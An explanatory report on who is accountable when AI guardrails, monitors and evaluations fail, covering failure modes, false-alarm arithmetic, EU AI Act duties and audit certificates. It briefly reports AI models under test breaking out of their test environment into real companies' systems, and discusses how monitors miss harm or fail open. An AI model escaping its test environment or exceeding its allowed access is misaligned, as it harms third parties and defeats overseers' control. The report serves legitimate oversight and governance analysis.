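# Who is accountable when AI oversight tools fail

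## What AI oversight tools do and how they fail

AI oversight tools detect, block or measure harmful behaviour by AI systems. Some monitor a system in use, some filter its inputs and outputs, and some test it, usually before release. Organisations that run AI often buy these tools from outside firms. When a purchased tool fails and someone is harmed, at least two organisations had a part in it, the operator of the AI and the vendor of the tool. Regulators can often reach the operator more easily, even though the vendor often knows more about what went wrong.

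Suppose a bank offers its customers a chat assistant that runs on an AI company's language model. Software from another firm reads every message between the customers and the model and blocks the ones it classes as harmful, such as attempts to get someone else's account details or requests for help with laundering money. That software is a guardrail, and the firm that sells it is an oversight vendor, an outside supplier of guardrails, monitors or evaluations.

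The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, calls two of the roles "provider" and "deployer". A provider develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, as the bank does, but people also use the word loosely for any vendor's customer that runs AI. The bank may also rely on a certifier, an outside body that attests that a product or organisation meets a standard. None of this is very new to banks, which already use RegTech, software that helps firms comply with regulation, for instance by screening payments against sanctions lists.

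### What the tools do, and what the buyer can see

A guardrail screens an AI system's inputs or outputs and blocks some of them. Microsoft describes its version as a set of controls, each specifying a risk, where to scan for it and how to respond. In an assistant that serves customers, for example, a guardrail can scan the customer's message and the assistant's reply. If the assistant can also use other software to look up a balance or make a transfer, the guardrail can scan the assistant's instructions to that software and the data that comes back.

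A monitor watches the system in use and raises alerts, but someone else decides how to respond. Whether a tool is a monitor or a guardrail depends more on how its output is used than on the software. For example, OpenAI offers a moderation model that returns a yes-or-no flag, a list of harm categories and a score between 0 and 1 for each. OpenAI's *Moderation* advises customers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block. The bank has a guardrail if it blocks whatever the model flags, and a monitor if it sends flagged messages to a review team. The bank makes that choice, and a court or regulator may well ask about it.

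An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves, and the buyer gets a report. It matters who ordered the report, and Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) sort audits on that basis in *Outsider Oversight*. A company conducts a first-party audit on its own products, a contractual counterparty or a firm it hires conducts a second-party audit, and an ostensibly independent body conducts a third-party audit. They add that people use these labels inconsistently, since some call a consultant a "third party" even though the company being audited pays the bill.

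The bank can see its own guardrail settings, the messages that the software blocked and whatever the vendor publishes. The vendor may publish a fair amount without showing how often the guardrail misses harmful messages at the bank. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists the harm categories, describes the training data in broad terms and gives an accuracy score for each category, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well the model separates harmful from harmless text across all possible cut-offs (1 would be perfect). The bank can't learn from it the miss rate at its own cut-off on its own messages. The tests also date from the model's release in September 2024, and OpenAI plans continual upgrades and warns that customers who rely on the model's scores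 may have to recalibrate.

Microsoft trained and tested its text filter for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm in eight languages. It says quality "might vary" in other languages and tells customers to do their own testing in all cases. This is candid, but it leaves customers to find out whether the filter works without being able to look inside it.

Monitors and evaluations are opaque in other ways. If a monitor raises no alerts for a month, the bank can't tell from that alone whether nothing happened or the monitor missed something. The bank can read an evaluation's conclusions but may never see the test questions or learn what the tester left out or how much access the tester had.

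### Six kinds of failure

The most obvious failure is a missed detection, or false negative, in which the tool lets a harmful event through. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes how tests keep finding gaps in monitors and guardrails, and how developers now layer several safeguards so that the failure of one does less damage. A miss can also result from how the tool is configured, even if its classifier is good. In Microsoft's system, a guardrail that a customer attaches to an AI agent fully overrides the one on the underlying model, so if the bank forgets to switch on scanning of the agent's instructions to other software, nothing scans them. The documentation can also be confusing. Microsoft labels the setting that flags content "at low severity and above" as the "least restrictive", although it flags the most content.

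The opposite failure is a false alarm, or false positive, in which the tool flags or blocks something harmless. For example, a customer who writes to the bank to report fraud gets a refusal because the message describes fraud. The bank can loosen its settings but can't repair the classifier. Microsoft directs customers with persistent false positives to its support staff.

Guardrails can also stop working, which either blocks all traffic or lets all of it through, depending on the design. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes the second design. If the filter is down or too slow, the request still completes, unfiltered, with an ordinary success code. The only sign is an error message in one field of the response, so a bank whose programmers never wrote a check for that field would not know the filter had failed.

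Attackers can also compromise the tool. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published a malicious version of guardrails-ai, an open-source guardrail library, on the public index from which Python programmers install packages. The code stole credentials and used them to spread to other packages, according to OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source software flaws. Security researchers spotted the malicious version within about two hours. The maintainers saw no evidence that user data had leaked through their own systems, but in OSV's *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026) they told anyone who had installed that version to treat the machine as potentially compromised. Guardrails attract attackers because they read everything and may run on machines that hold valuable passwords.

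Evaluations in particular can fail by producing a misleading report, even when every number in it is correct. Raji and colleagues give the example of Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company that advertised itself as "100% accurate across all demographic groups" under a civil-liberties group's test method, while the legal challenges it faced concerned where it got its images of faces. A test can also mislead by what it omits. Until 2019, the US standards agency's regular test of facial-recognition products did not measure differences between demographic groups, so for years it missed error rates up to 100 times higher for Asian and African American people than for white men.

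Finally, the tool or the test can cause harm directly. A monitor that stores customers' messages can leak them. AI models under test can also get outside the test environment, as in the 2026 breaches involving the evaluation firm Irregular, when models broke into real companies' systems.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose the bank's assistant handles 1,000,000 messages a month, and 1 in 1,000 is harmful. The guardrail catches 95% of the harmful messages and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones.

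Suppose a guardrail screens one million messages, 1,000 of them harmful. It blocks 950 of the harmful messages and misses 50. It also blocks 1% of the 999,000 harmless messages, which makes 9,990 false alarms. Of the 10,940 messages it blocks, about 9% are harmful, and the rest come from customers who did nothing wrong.

Write *h* for the share of messages that are harmful, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate. The share of blocks that are correct is then

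*hd* / (*hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*).

When *h* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. If 1 message in 100 were harmful, the same guardrail would be right in about 49% of its blocks. So a vendor can quote an honest figure from one customer that is badly wrong for another using the same software.

The assumed rates favor the vendor. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested four dedicated guards, models built only to classify content, on the same set of items drawn from seven safety benchmarks. Applied to the bank's million messages, the measured rates would give the following results.

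| Guardrail | Missed | False alarms | Missed detections a month | False alarms a month | Correct share of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's example | 5% | 1% | 50 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 34.5% | 4.8% | 345 | about 48,000 | 1.3% |
| WildGuard | 10.9% | 13.1% | 109 | about 131,000 | 0.7% |
| ShieldGemma | 50.2% | 3.8% | 502 | about 38,000 | 1.3% |
| Aegis | 16.7% | 18.7% | 167 | about 187,000 | 0.4% |

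These projections are probably too pessimistic. Half of Hu's items were harmful, and some of the harmless ones came from a benchmark whose designers wrote them to look dangerous. People asking about overdraft fees should trigger fewer false alarms. *PGuard* (2026), which presents a new family of guardrails, reports that on harmless real-world traffic its variants blocked on average between 3.69% and 5.05% of text queries, and 0.60% or less of queries mixing text and images. So a false-alarm rate of 1% is attainable in some settings but optimistic for a text assistant.

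The same problem arises wherever software is used to find something rare. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested AI models that check papers for bad citations. If 2% of citations are bad, only 4.0% of the flags from one model, GPT-5.1, are correct, and the rest are false alarms.

### Why a miss alone does not prove a defect

Suppose one of the 50 missed messages leads to a customer losing their savings. The customer's lawyer points out that the guardrail was meant to stop exactly this kind of message and didn't, which raises the question of whether it was defective.

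One missed message does not show that a guardrail performed worse than its vendor promised. A guardrail that performs exactly as promised still misses 50 harmful messages a month, and this could be one of them. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point with an imagined skin-cancer detector that its developers expect to be 94% accurate. If it is that accurate, they can call every wrong diagnosis an expected one.

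An unusual rate of misses would be evidence that something has changed. If a tool averages about 50 misses a month and the misses are independent of one another, the monthly total will fall between about 36 and 64 in nineteen months out of twenty. Sixty misses in a month would be unremarkable, but a hundred would be very hard to attribute to chance, although the cause might still be a change in the traffic rather than the tool.

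The bank can't easily count the guardrail's misses. It sees the 10,940 messages that the guardrail blocked, but the 50 misses are among the 989,060 that went through. Staff who read those messages at random would have to read nearly 20,000, on average, to find each miss.

Accountability for an error can also depend on who chose the tool's settings. Hu found that models with fewer false alarms tend to miss more, so a bank that lowers a tool's sensitivity to avoid annoying its customers may also increase the number of misses. In that case, the vendor can fairly say that the tool worked as the bank configured it.

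The vendor can still be at fault. Cooper and colleagues worry that developers will present every error as a statistical inevitability, so that nobody looks for carelessness. A vendor that advertised 95% after testing on easy examples has done something wrong, even if each miss looks like bad luck.

### Many hands, and three meanings of "accountable"

When many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to assign responsibility to any one of them. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, and it predates AI. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing and listed it among four barriers to accountability. The others were the habits of treating bugs as unavoidable and blaming the computer, and the software industry's practice of owning its products while disclaiming liability for them. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, which Nissenbaum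 co-wrote, argues that machine learning has strengthened all four barriers.

Nissenbaum's problem of many hands was largely about the teams and organisations that put a system together. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, apply it to chains of separate companies, each of which keeps control of its own component and rents it to the next. A company in such a chain can see its direct suppliers and customers, and perhaps one step further. They call this limit the accountability horizon. The bank knows its guardrail vendor but may not know that the vendor rents its servers from a larger company, as specialist AI firms typically do, including those that sell "ethical AI" services. The vendor may not know what the bank's customers ask about. Often nobody has both kinds of knowledge, though both are needed to assess the risk.

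More recent work describes the same problem but does not solve it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that a risk can arise from how components interact, in which case no supplier ever saw it. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that researchers have still done little to document who depends on whom.

Being "accountable" can mean having to explain one's conduct, having to pay, or being open to official sanction. On the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition, which Cooper and colleagues adopt, an accountable party must explain and justify its conduct to a forum such as a regulator, a court or a parliament, which passes judgment. The forum may also be able to impose sanctions, such as a fine or the loss of a licence. Lawyers call having to pay liability, which differs from official sanction because a fine need not compensate anybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of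 Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often confuse liability with responsibility, but the party that pays may simply be the one that can afford to.

If a bank writes its own guardrail and gets it wrong, the bank alone has to explain the failure, pay for it and answer to its supervisor. If the bank instead buys the guardrail from a vendor that no regulator supervises, the vendor could explain the failure but doesn't have to unless the contract or a court compels it. The supervisor can demand an explanation from the bank, but the bank cannot inspect the tool and can only pass on what the vendor chooses to tell it. The supervisor can fine the bank but not the vendor, and customers will claim against the bank because they dealt with it.

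Holding a bank responsible for its vendors gives it a reason to choose them well, but this works only as far as the bank can tell a good guardrail from a bad one, which the arithmetic above gives some reason to doubt. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes to keep the user's responsibility but extend responsibility to the other contributors, according to what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. The US telecommunications agency NTIA suggested in *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024) that independent testing might depend both on exposing some testers, perhaps auditors, to liability and on protecting others, perhaps researchers, from it.

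### The legal terms

Most claims for money start from a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm a particular person or group. A claimant can more easily argue that the bank owes this duty to its customers than that the vendor does, because the vendor never dealt with them. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. Where it applies to defective products, the claimant still has to prove a defect, which could be hard because 50 misses a month are expected.

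Negligent misrepresentation means carelessly giving false information that someone justifiably relies on, losing money as a result. It fits the misleading report better than the missed message. The bank bought the guardrail because an evaluator vouched for it, but the evaluator had not done the work. Pure economic loss is financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. The customer's lost savings are an example, and many courts allow claims for such losses only in limited circumstances.

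A liability cap is a contract term that limits how much one party can recover from the other. If the bank's contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, or $200,000, and the bank has to pay its customers $5 million, the bank bears at least $4.8 million of the loss, even if the vendor admits it was entirely responsible for the failure.

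## Finding each party's duties under the EU AI Act

A liability cap doesn't change the duties that the bank or its vendor has to a regulator. In the EU, those duties depend mainly on the AI Act, which has no category for oversight vendors. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) sorts the firms in an AI supply chain into foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers, and a firm that sells guardrails isn't obviously any of these. Its duties depend on the kind of tool it sells, the system that the tool becomes part of, and the name the tool is marketed under.

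Most of the relevant rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the Act, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, meaning AI in certain regulated products and in sensitive uses such as hiring and lending. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The dates are now as follows.

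| From | Rules |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of companies that provide general-purpose AI models; rules for notified bodies |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine those companies; the duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring |
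| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

Articles 25 and 26, which are part of the high-risk rules, divide duties among suppliers, providers and deployers. A high-risk system that is on the market before the rules start to apply to it is exempt until someone significantly changes its design, and so are later copies of the same model. An employer could therefore buy a hiring system in 2029 that the high-risk rules do not cover. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

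### Is the tool an AI system?

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, following non-binding Commission guidelines, breaks this definition into seven elements, of which inference is the important one for oversight tools. The bank's guardrail infers because it learned from examples to recognise harmful messages. A list of forbidden words typed by an employee is not an AI system, since recital 12 of the Act excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. An evaluator's report isn't an AI system either, although the software that graded the answers may be one.

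A vendor that sells an AI system under its own name is a provider. It has very few duties under the Act if the system is not high-risk and does not chat with people or generate content. It must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, but since July the Act has made clear that nobody has to guarantee any particular level of understanding. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that free and open-source AI systems fall outside the Act unless they are high-risk or come under the prohibitions or the transparency rules.

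### Is it a safety component?

A vendor's guardrail is meant to make something safer, but it usually doesn't count as a "safety component", the classification that would make it high-risk. Under the definition that the European Parliament and Council adopted in July, a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce dangers to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them.

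The vendor has some influence over the first test, because "intended purpose" means the use that the provider specifies, including in its sales materials. Advertising a monitor as protecting patients is therefore evidence that it qualifies. But if the monitor's failure would endanger health and safety, it qualifies even if the vendor calls it a convenience feature.

A safety component is high-risk only in certain cases. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* gives two conditions that must both hold: the AI is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I, and that product needs an outside conformity assessment. Annex III separately covers safety components of critical infrastructure such as electricity and water supply. Recital 55 excludes components used only for cybersecurity from this second category, so a filter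 that just stops attackers from manipulating a power company's AI would not count.

Suppose a monitor watches the AI in an insulin pump and stops the pump when a dose looks wrong. Because the monitor is a safety component and the pump needs an outside assessment, the monitor is itself a high-risk AI system. If the pump's manufacturer sells the monitor with the pump under its own name, Article 25(3) makes the manufacturer the provider, and the firm that developed the monitor becomes a supplier. The bank's guardrail is clearly not high-risk on these grounds, because the chat assistant is not part of a regulated product. This would be true even if one argued that a customer's savings are "property".

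### Is it part of a high-risk system?

A tool that is not high-risk in itself may still be part of a high-risk system. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruiting and evaluating workers and assessing individuals' creditworthiness. Under Article 6(3), a provider can treat a system on the list as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that judgment and register the system, and a system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. The Commission released draft guidelines on classification in May 2026, and the law firm Osborne Clarke wrote in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

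Nearly all of each party's duties under the EU AI Act depend on whether the system is high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system must meet requirements on risk management, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Its suppliers must reach a written agreement with it, and its deployers have duties of their own. None of these duties apply to systems that are not high-risk.

One new rule makes guardrails matter whatever a system's risk category. Since 2 December 2026, a provider may not market an AI system that can foreseeably and reproducibly generate the banned sexual material unless the system has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Recital 12 of the amendments lists prompt guardrails, content classification and abuse detection as possible measures. Safeguards are adequate under the recital if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or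 sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A single image that slips through therefore probably would not put the provider in breach, but a guardrail that performs far below the state of the art could. The image generator's provider would face the fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The rule places no duty on the guardrail's vendor.

### Whose name is on it?

A customer can become the provider without writing any software. Under the European Commission's *Article 25* (consolidated text as of July 2026), a firm takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or repurposes an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The new provider needs, among other things, a conformity assessment, an EU declaration of conformity, a CE marking and an entry in the EU's register.

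A firm that only rebrands a system can agree by contract that another party will have the obligations, but the Act makes no such allowance for a firm that modifies or repurposes one.

A modification is "substantial" if the provider did not foresee it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. A company that changes an oversight tool could therefore become the provider without realizing it. Suppose the provider of a hiring system relied on a particular monitor to meet the accuracy requirements, and an employer switches the monitor off or installs a cheaper one. The employer may have become the provider, unless the original provider had planned for a change of monitor in its assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, was still developing guidelines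 on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain, so for now employers have to guess which changes count as substantial.

The original provider stops being the provider of that specific system, but it has to cooperate with the new provider. Since July the Act has specified that this includes sharing technical documentation and known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. Customers of an oversight tool can't discover these failure modes alone. Unfortunately, the original provider can avoid all of these duties with one sentence in its terms of service clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

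### The written agreement with suppliers

Article 25(4) is the closest the Act comes to regulating oversight vendors. The provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for that system must specify in writing the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. This applies whether or not the tool is an AI system, so it covers the vendor of a word list. Recital 88 includes model testing and evaluation among the things such suppliers do, which suggests that outside testers are also covered.

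A provider that relies on another company's monitor would probably need to know its error rates and how they were measured, be told about updates, and have access to its logs. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, argues that the supplier must at least hand over anything relevant to compliance that the provider cannot reasonably get for itself. On this reading, the parties can decide how they cooperate but cannot waive the duty, and the supplier can refuse requests that aren't tied to a specific obligation. Schnurr also suggests that the more an input affects the system's risks, the more a provider should be able to ask for. By that standard, a monitor's supplier should have to disclose a great deal.

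Vendors will object that error rates and test methods are trade secrets. Article 25(5) expressly protects trade secrets only in relation to paragraphs 2 and 3. Suppliers under paragraph 4 must rely on recital 88, which helps courts interpret the Act but is not itself a rule. Schnurr suggests that suppliers could give the most sensitive material to a trusted third party or a regulator, but concedes that Article 25 provides no separate legal basis for either.

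The most contentious question is how far up the supply chain the duty reaches. Schnurr would limit it to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system, and would let suppliers rule out high-risk use in their terms unless they knew of it and had accepted it. There are good practical reasons for this. For example, the operator of a search engine that an AI agent calls can't sign an agreement with a firm it has never heard of. But the Act contains neither limit, and both would suit large suppliers. The paper is part of a series that received support or input from companies including Microsoft, which sells guardrails, although Schnurr takes sole responsibility for the conclusions. If the limits apply, the firm that hosts the guardrail vendor's servers has no duty to the provider of the hiring system, and the accountability horizon that Cobbe and colleagues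 described stays where it was.

Free and open-source tools and components are exempt, unless they are general-purpose AI models. The exemption covers libraries like guardrails-ai, which an attacker compromised in May 2026. A provider that builds on such a library can read the code but has no right to help from its maintainers. The exemption presumably does not cover a company that sells a hosted version of the library.

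#### When the agreement is missing or weak

If the provider has no agreement with the vendor, it still has to meet all its obligations under the Act, which doesn't supply standard terms to replace the missing agreement. The vendor's refusal to supply an accuracy figure doesn't excuse the provider from having one, so the provider's realistic choices are to test the tool itself or find another vendor. The same applies if the agreement promises too little, for instance only "reasonable assistance" and a copy of the marketing material.

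Under the July amendments, a firm that breaches Article 25(2) or 25(4) will face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower ceilings for smaller firms. The new provision refers to the obligations of "providers and operators", and Article 3 defines operators as providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. Authorities could therefore fine a vendor whose guardrail is an AI system, because that vendor is a provider. A firm that sells only a word list or a testing service must also make the agreement, but this wording does not seem to let authorities fine it for failing to do so.

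Article 25 allows the AI Office to publish voluntary model terms for contracts, free of charge. In June, Schnurr was still discussing what they might contain. The European Commission's *Model Clauses for High-Risk AI* (2025) have a similar name but are for public bodies that buy AI systems. According to their disclaimer, they are a working document and do not reflect an official Commission position. A provider could borrow from them, but they were not written for its contract with a monitor's vendor.

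### What deployers owe

Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, the deployer of a high-risk system must use it according to the provider's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, and if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial services law already requires, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*.

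The deployer's duty to keep logs covers only logs under its control. If an oversight tool's logs are stored on a vendor's servers, the contract may decide whether the deployer controls them. Changing the tool's settings can also matter. If the instructions specify a sensitivity setting for the monitor, a deployer that lowers it to reduce false alarms is no longer following the instructions.

A deployer that relies on a vendor still has all of these duties. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, by a consultant who prepares firms for the Act, describes "That is the vendor's job" as a common misconception among deployers. A deployer can use a bought-in monitor, but someone at the deployer has to understand the alerts and have the authority to stop the system. Careful reliance on a reputable vendor may still reduce a fine, because authorities must consider negligence and the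 measures the operator took under Article 99. Banks fulfil the monitoring duty by following the governance rules of their own sector.

### Notified bodies and model evaluators

When a high-risk system needs an outside assessment, it is carried out by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has vetted and designated. Article 31 requires the body to be independent of the provider it assesses and that provider's competitors, and bars it from designing, marketing or advising on the systems it assesses. It must have competent staff, and it must carry liability insurance unless the state assumes the liability. Authorities can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaching these requirements.

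Few systems will need assessment by a notified body. Among the uses in Annex III, the European Parliament and Council note that the notified-body procedure currently concerns only biometric systems, so the provider of a hiring system assesses its own system. For AI in medical devices and other regulated products, the assessment follows the product's own legislation. Notified bodies that already work under those laws can also assess the AI if an authority has checked their independence and competence, but they must apply for designation under the Act by late January 2028.

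The Act has nothing comparable for firms that evaluate general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots. Article 55 requires the provider of a model with "systemic risk", broadly one of the most capable, to evaluate it and conduct adversarial testing, but the provider may do this itself. The requirement to use outside evaluators comes from the 2025 Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can use to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have "adequately qualified" independent external evaluators test the model, unless the model is similarly safe to one that has already passed or the company searched early enough and found nobody suitable.

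Under the Code, a qualified evaluator must have expertise in the risk, skill at evaluating models, and adequate information security, and must agree to protect the provider's confidential information. The Code does not require insurance, and there is no public register of approved evaluators. The model's provider decides whether an evaluator is good enough. If the evaluation is worthless, the Commission can demand documents from the provider and fine it, but the Act gives the Commission no equivalent power over the evaluator.

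A company also remains responsible when it hires an evaluator. The Code requires signatories to say who is responsible for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) treats all four as roles at the provider. Critics think this trusts companies too much. An open letter from The Future Society and two other organisations argued that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, November 2026).

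### Who reports a serious incident

A "serious incident" is a malfunction or other incident that directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property, or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. "Indirectly" probably covers harm that a monitor should have caught.

Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened. The provider has 15 days after learning of the incident, 10 if someone died, and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A deployer that spots a serious incident must inform the provider first, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. If the same company makes both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, the report generally goes to the AI Office.

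An oversight vendor has no role in this reporting sequence unless its tool is itself a high-risk system. Otherwise, only a contract can oblige it to tell anyone about a failure, even though it may well be the first to know, because it sees the alerts and may notice the same failure at several customers at once. The reporting rule formally took effect on 2 August 2026, but it is doubtful whether anyone has to report under it yet, because the rules that define high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027.

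Article 55 already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Code sets deadlines of between two and 15 days, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Uuk also reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on recent incidents, including how many there were, how they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

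### Three tools

**The chatbot guardrail.** The bank's guardrail is an AI system because it was trained to classify messages. It is not a safety component of a regulated product, and answering customers' questions is not one of the sensitive uses in Annex III. The bank offers the assistant under its own name, so it is probably the assistant's provider as well as its deployer, and it must make sure customers know they are talking to an AI. The vendor is the guardrail's provider and has almost no duties under the Act. If the guardrail misses a message and a customer loses their savings, quite possibly nobody has broken the Act. The customer would have to rely on other law, perhaps including the revised Product Liability Directive.

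Now suppose the bank lets the assistant decide who gets a loan. From 2 December 2027, the assistant would be a high-risk system and the bank would be its provider, and the bank would need a written agreement with the guardrail's vendor. If the vendor's terms exclude high-risk use, the bank may have to choose between changing vendors and not using the assistant for loan decisions.

Suppose a software company sells employers a system that ranks job applicants, and another firm's monitor checks the rankings for signs of discrimination. The ranking system is high-risk under the Act. The monitor probably isn't, as long as it only checks the ranking system. But if it starts to re-rank or reject applicants, it is evaluating candidates and becomes hard to distinguish from the ranking system.

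If the software company builds the monitor into its system, it needs an agreement with the monitor's vendor under Article 25(4). An employer that buys the monitor separately is in a much weaker position, because the article covers agreements between suppliers and the provider, and the employer is only a deployer. Article 26 requires the employer to monitor the system, but the employer has no statutory right to learn how often its monitor misses something. It would gain that right by becoming the provider, for instance by substantially modifying the system, but this would be very expensive.

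If the monitor then fails to detect months of discrimination, the software company must report the incident, and the employer must inform the software company once it identifies the problem. The monitor's vendor has no duty to report. No notified body will have reviewed any of this beforehand.

Suppose an AI company hires an outside firm to test whether its newest frontier model can carry out cyberattacks. The evaluator supplies a service rather than an AI system, and the model is not in a high-risk system, so Article 25(4) does not apply. The AI company has the duties under Article 55. If it signed the Code, it must also check that the evaluator is qualified. The evaluator has no direct duties to the Commission, even if it misses a dangerous capability.

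Tests can cause incidents too, as the breaches involving Irregular showed. The AI company would again have to report them, although it could dispute this if the model was unreleased. Article 3 excludes models in research and development "before they are placed on the market" from the definition of a general-purpose model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines weaken that argument, because they treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run. If the argument succeeded, a model's escape during pre-release testing could leave neither the company nor the evaluator with a duty to report it under Article 55.

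## Checking a certificate or accuracy claim before relying on it

Since EU law puts few duties on oversight vendors, a buyer mostly has to judge a tool by what the vendor provides, usually a security certificate or audit report and a performance figure such as "catches 99% of harmful messages". The certificate covers how the vendor runs its business, not how well the tool performs, so a vendor with an excellent certificate can still have a poor tool.

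### What the common certificates attest

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on a company's controls, which are its routines for tasks such as granting access, changing software and handling incidents. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria in five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is required. The company describes its own system and lists its own controls, and the auditor judges them against the criteria. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single day. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

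The bank might learn from its guardrail vendor's SOC 2 report that the vendor closes former employees' accounts within a day, but it almost certainly won't learn how many harmful messages the guardrail misses. "Processing integrity" is the SOC 2 category that comes closest to covering this, but the vendor decides whether to include it.

PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment cards, is more prescriptive. It has twelve main requirements, which the card companies impose through contracts. Large merchants and processors generally hire an assessor licensed by the card industry's standards council, while many small ones fill in a questionnaire. The assessment covers systems that store, process or transmit card data, and systems connected to them, so it can include a guardrail vendor's systems if the bank's customers type card numbers into the chat.

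ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is a standard for managing AI. An organisation that follows it has an AI policy, assesses risks and impacts, assigns responsibilities and reviews its own performance, but the standard sets no minimum detection rate. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) class it among guidance that organisations use mainly for internal governance, and note that standard training and accreditation for AI auditors are only beginning to appear. They want assessors to examine both how people built a system and what it does. They assume that good process leads to good results, but concede that proving this would take long studies across many fields.

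### Reading the report

The bank should first check the scope of the audit report. If the auditor examined the vendor's billing platform and not the service that classifies messages, the bank can't use the report to judge the guardrail. The bank should also check whether the auditor left out any suppliers, such as the cloud company that hosts the guardrail. Auditors call leaving suppliers out the carve-out method, and when they use it, the bank needs those suppliers' own reports. The bank should also find the list of "complementary user entity controls", the things customers must do for the vendor's controls to work. If customers are supposed to restrict who can change the guardrail's settings and the bank lets anyone do it, the vendor has a good defense when something goes wrong.

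The next thing to check is the period the audit covers, because an audit of the year to 30 June is no evidence about September. Vendors often fill the gap with a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed, but the vendor's management signs that letter, not the auditor.

The bank should look up the auditor's licence and its latest peer review, and ask who chose the firm and who pays it. The vendor usually does both. That doesn't make the report false, but experiments suggest that auditors report more honestly when someone else assigns and pays them.

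Next, the bank should read the results as well as the opinion. An auditor can give a clean ("unqualified") opinion and still list exceptions, such as two of 25 former employees keeping their access. Some controls may have gone untested because the vendor never had to use them, such as its procedures for handling a security incident in a year without one. The bank should write down everything the auditor did not examine, probably including the miss rate, the effect of model updates and much of the open-source code inside the tool.

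Many buyers do much less than this. Chio, who runs the software company Coverbase, describes procurement teams that demand a SOC 2 report and move on once they have it.

### Heartland and Target: compliant, then breached

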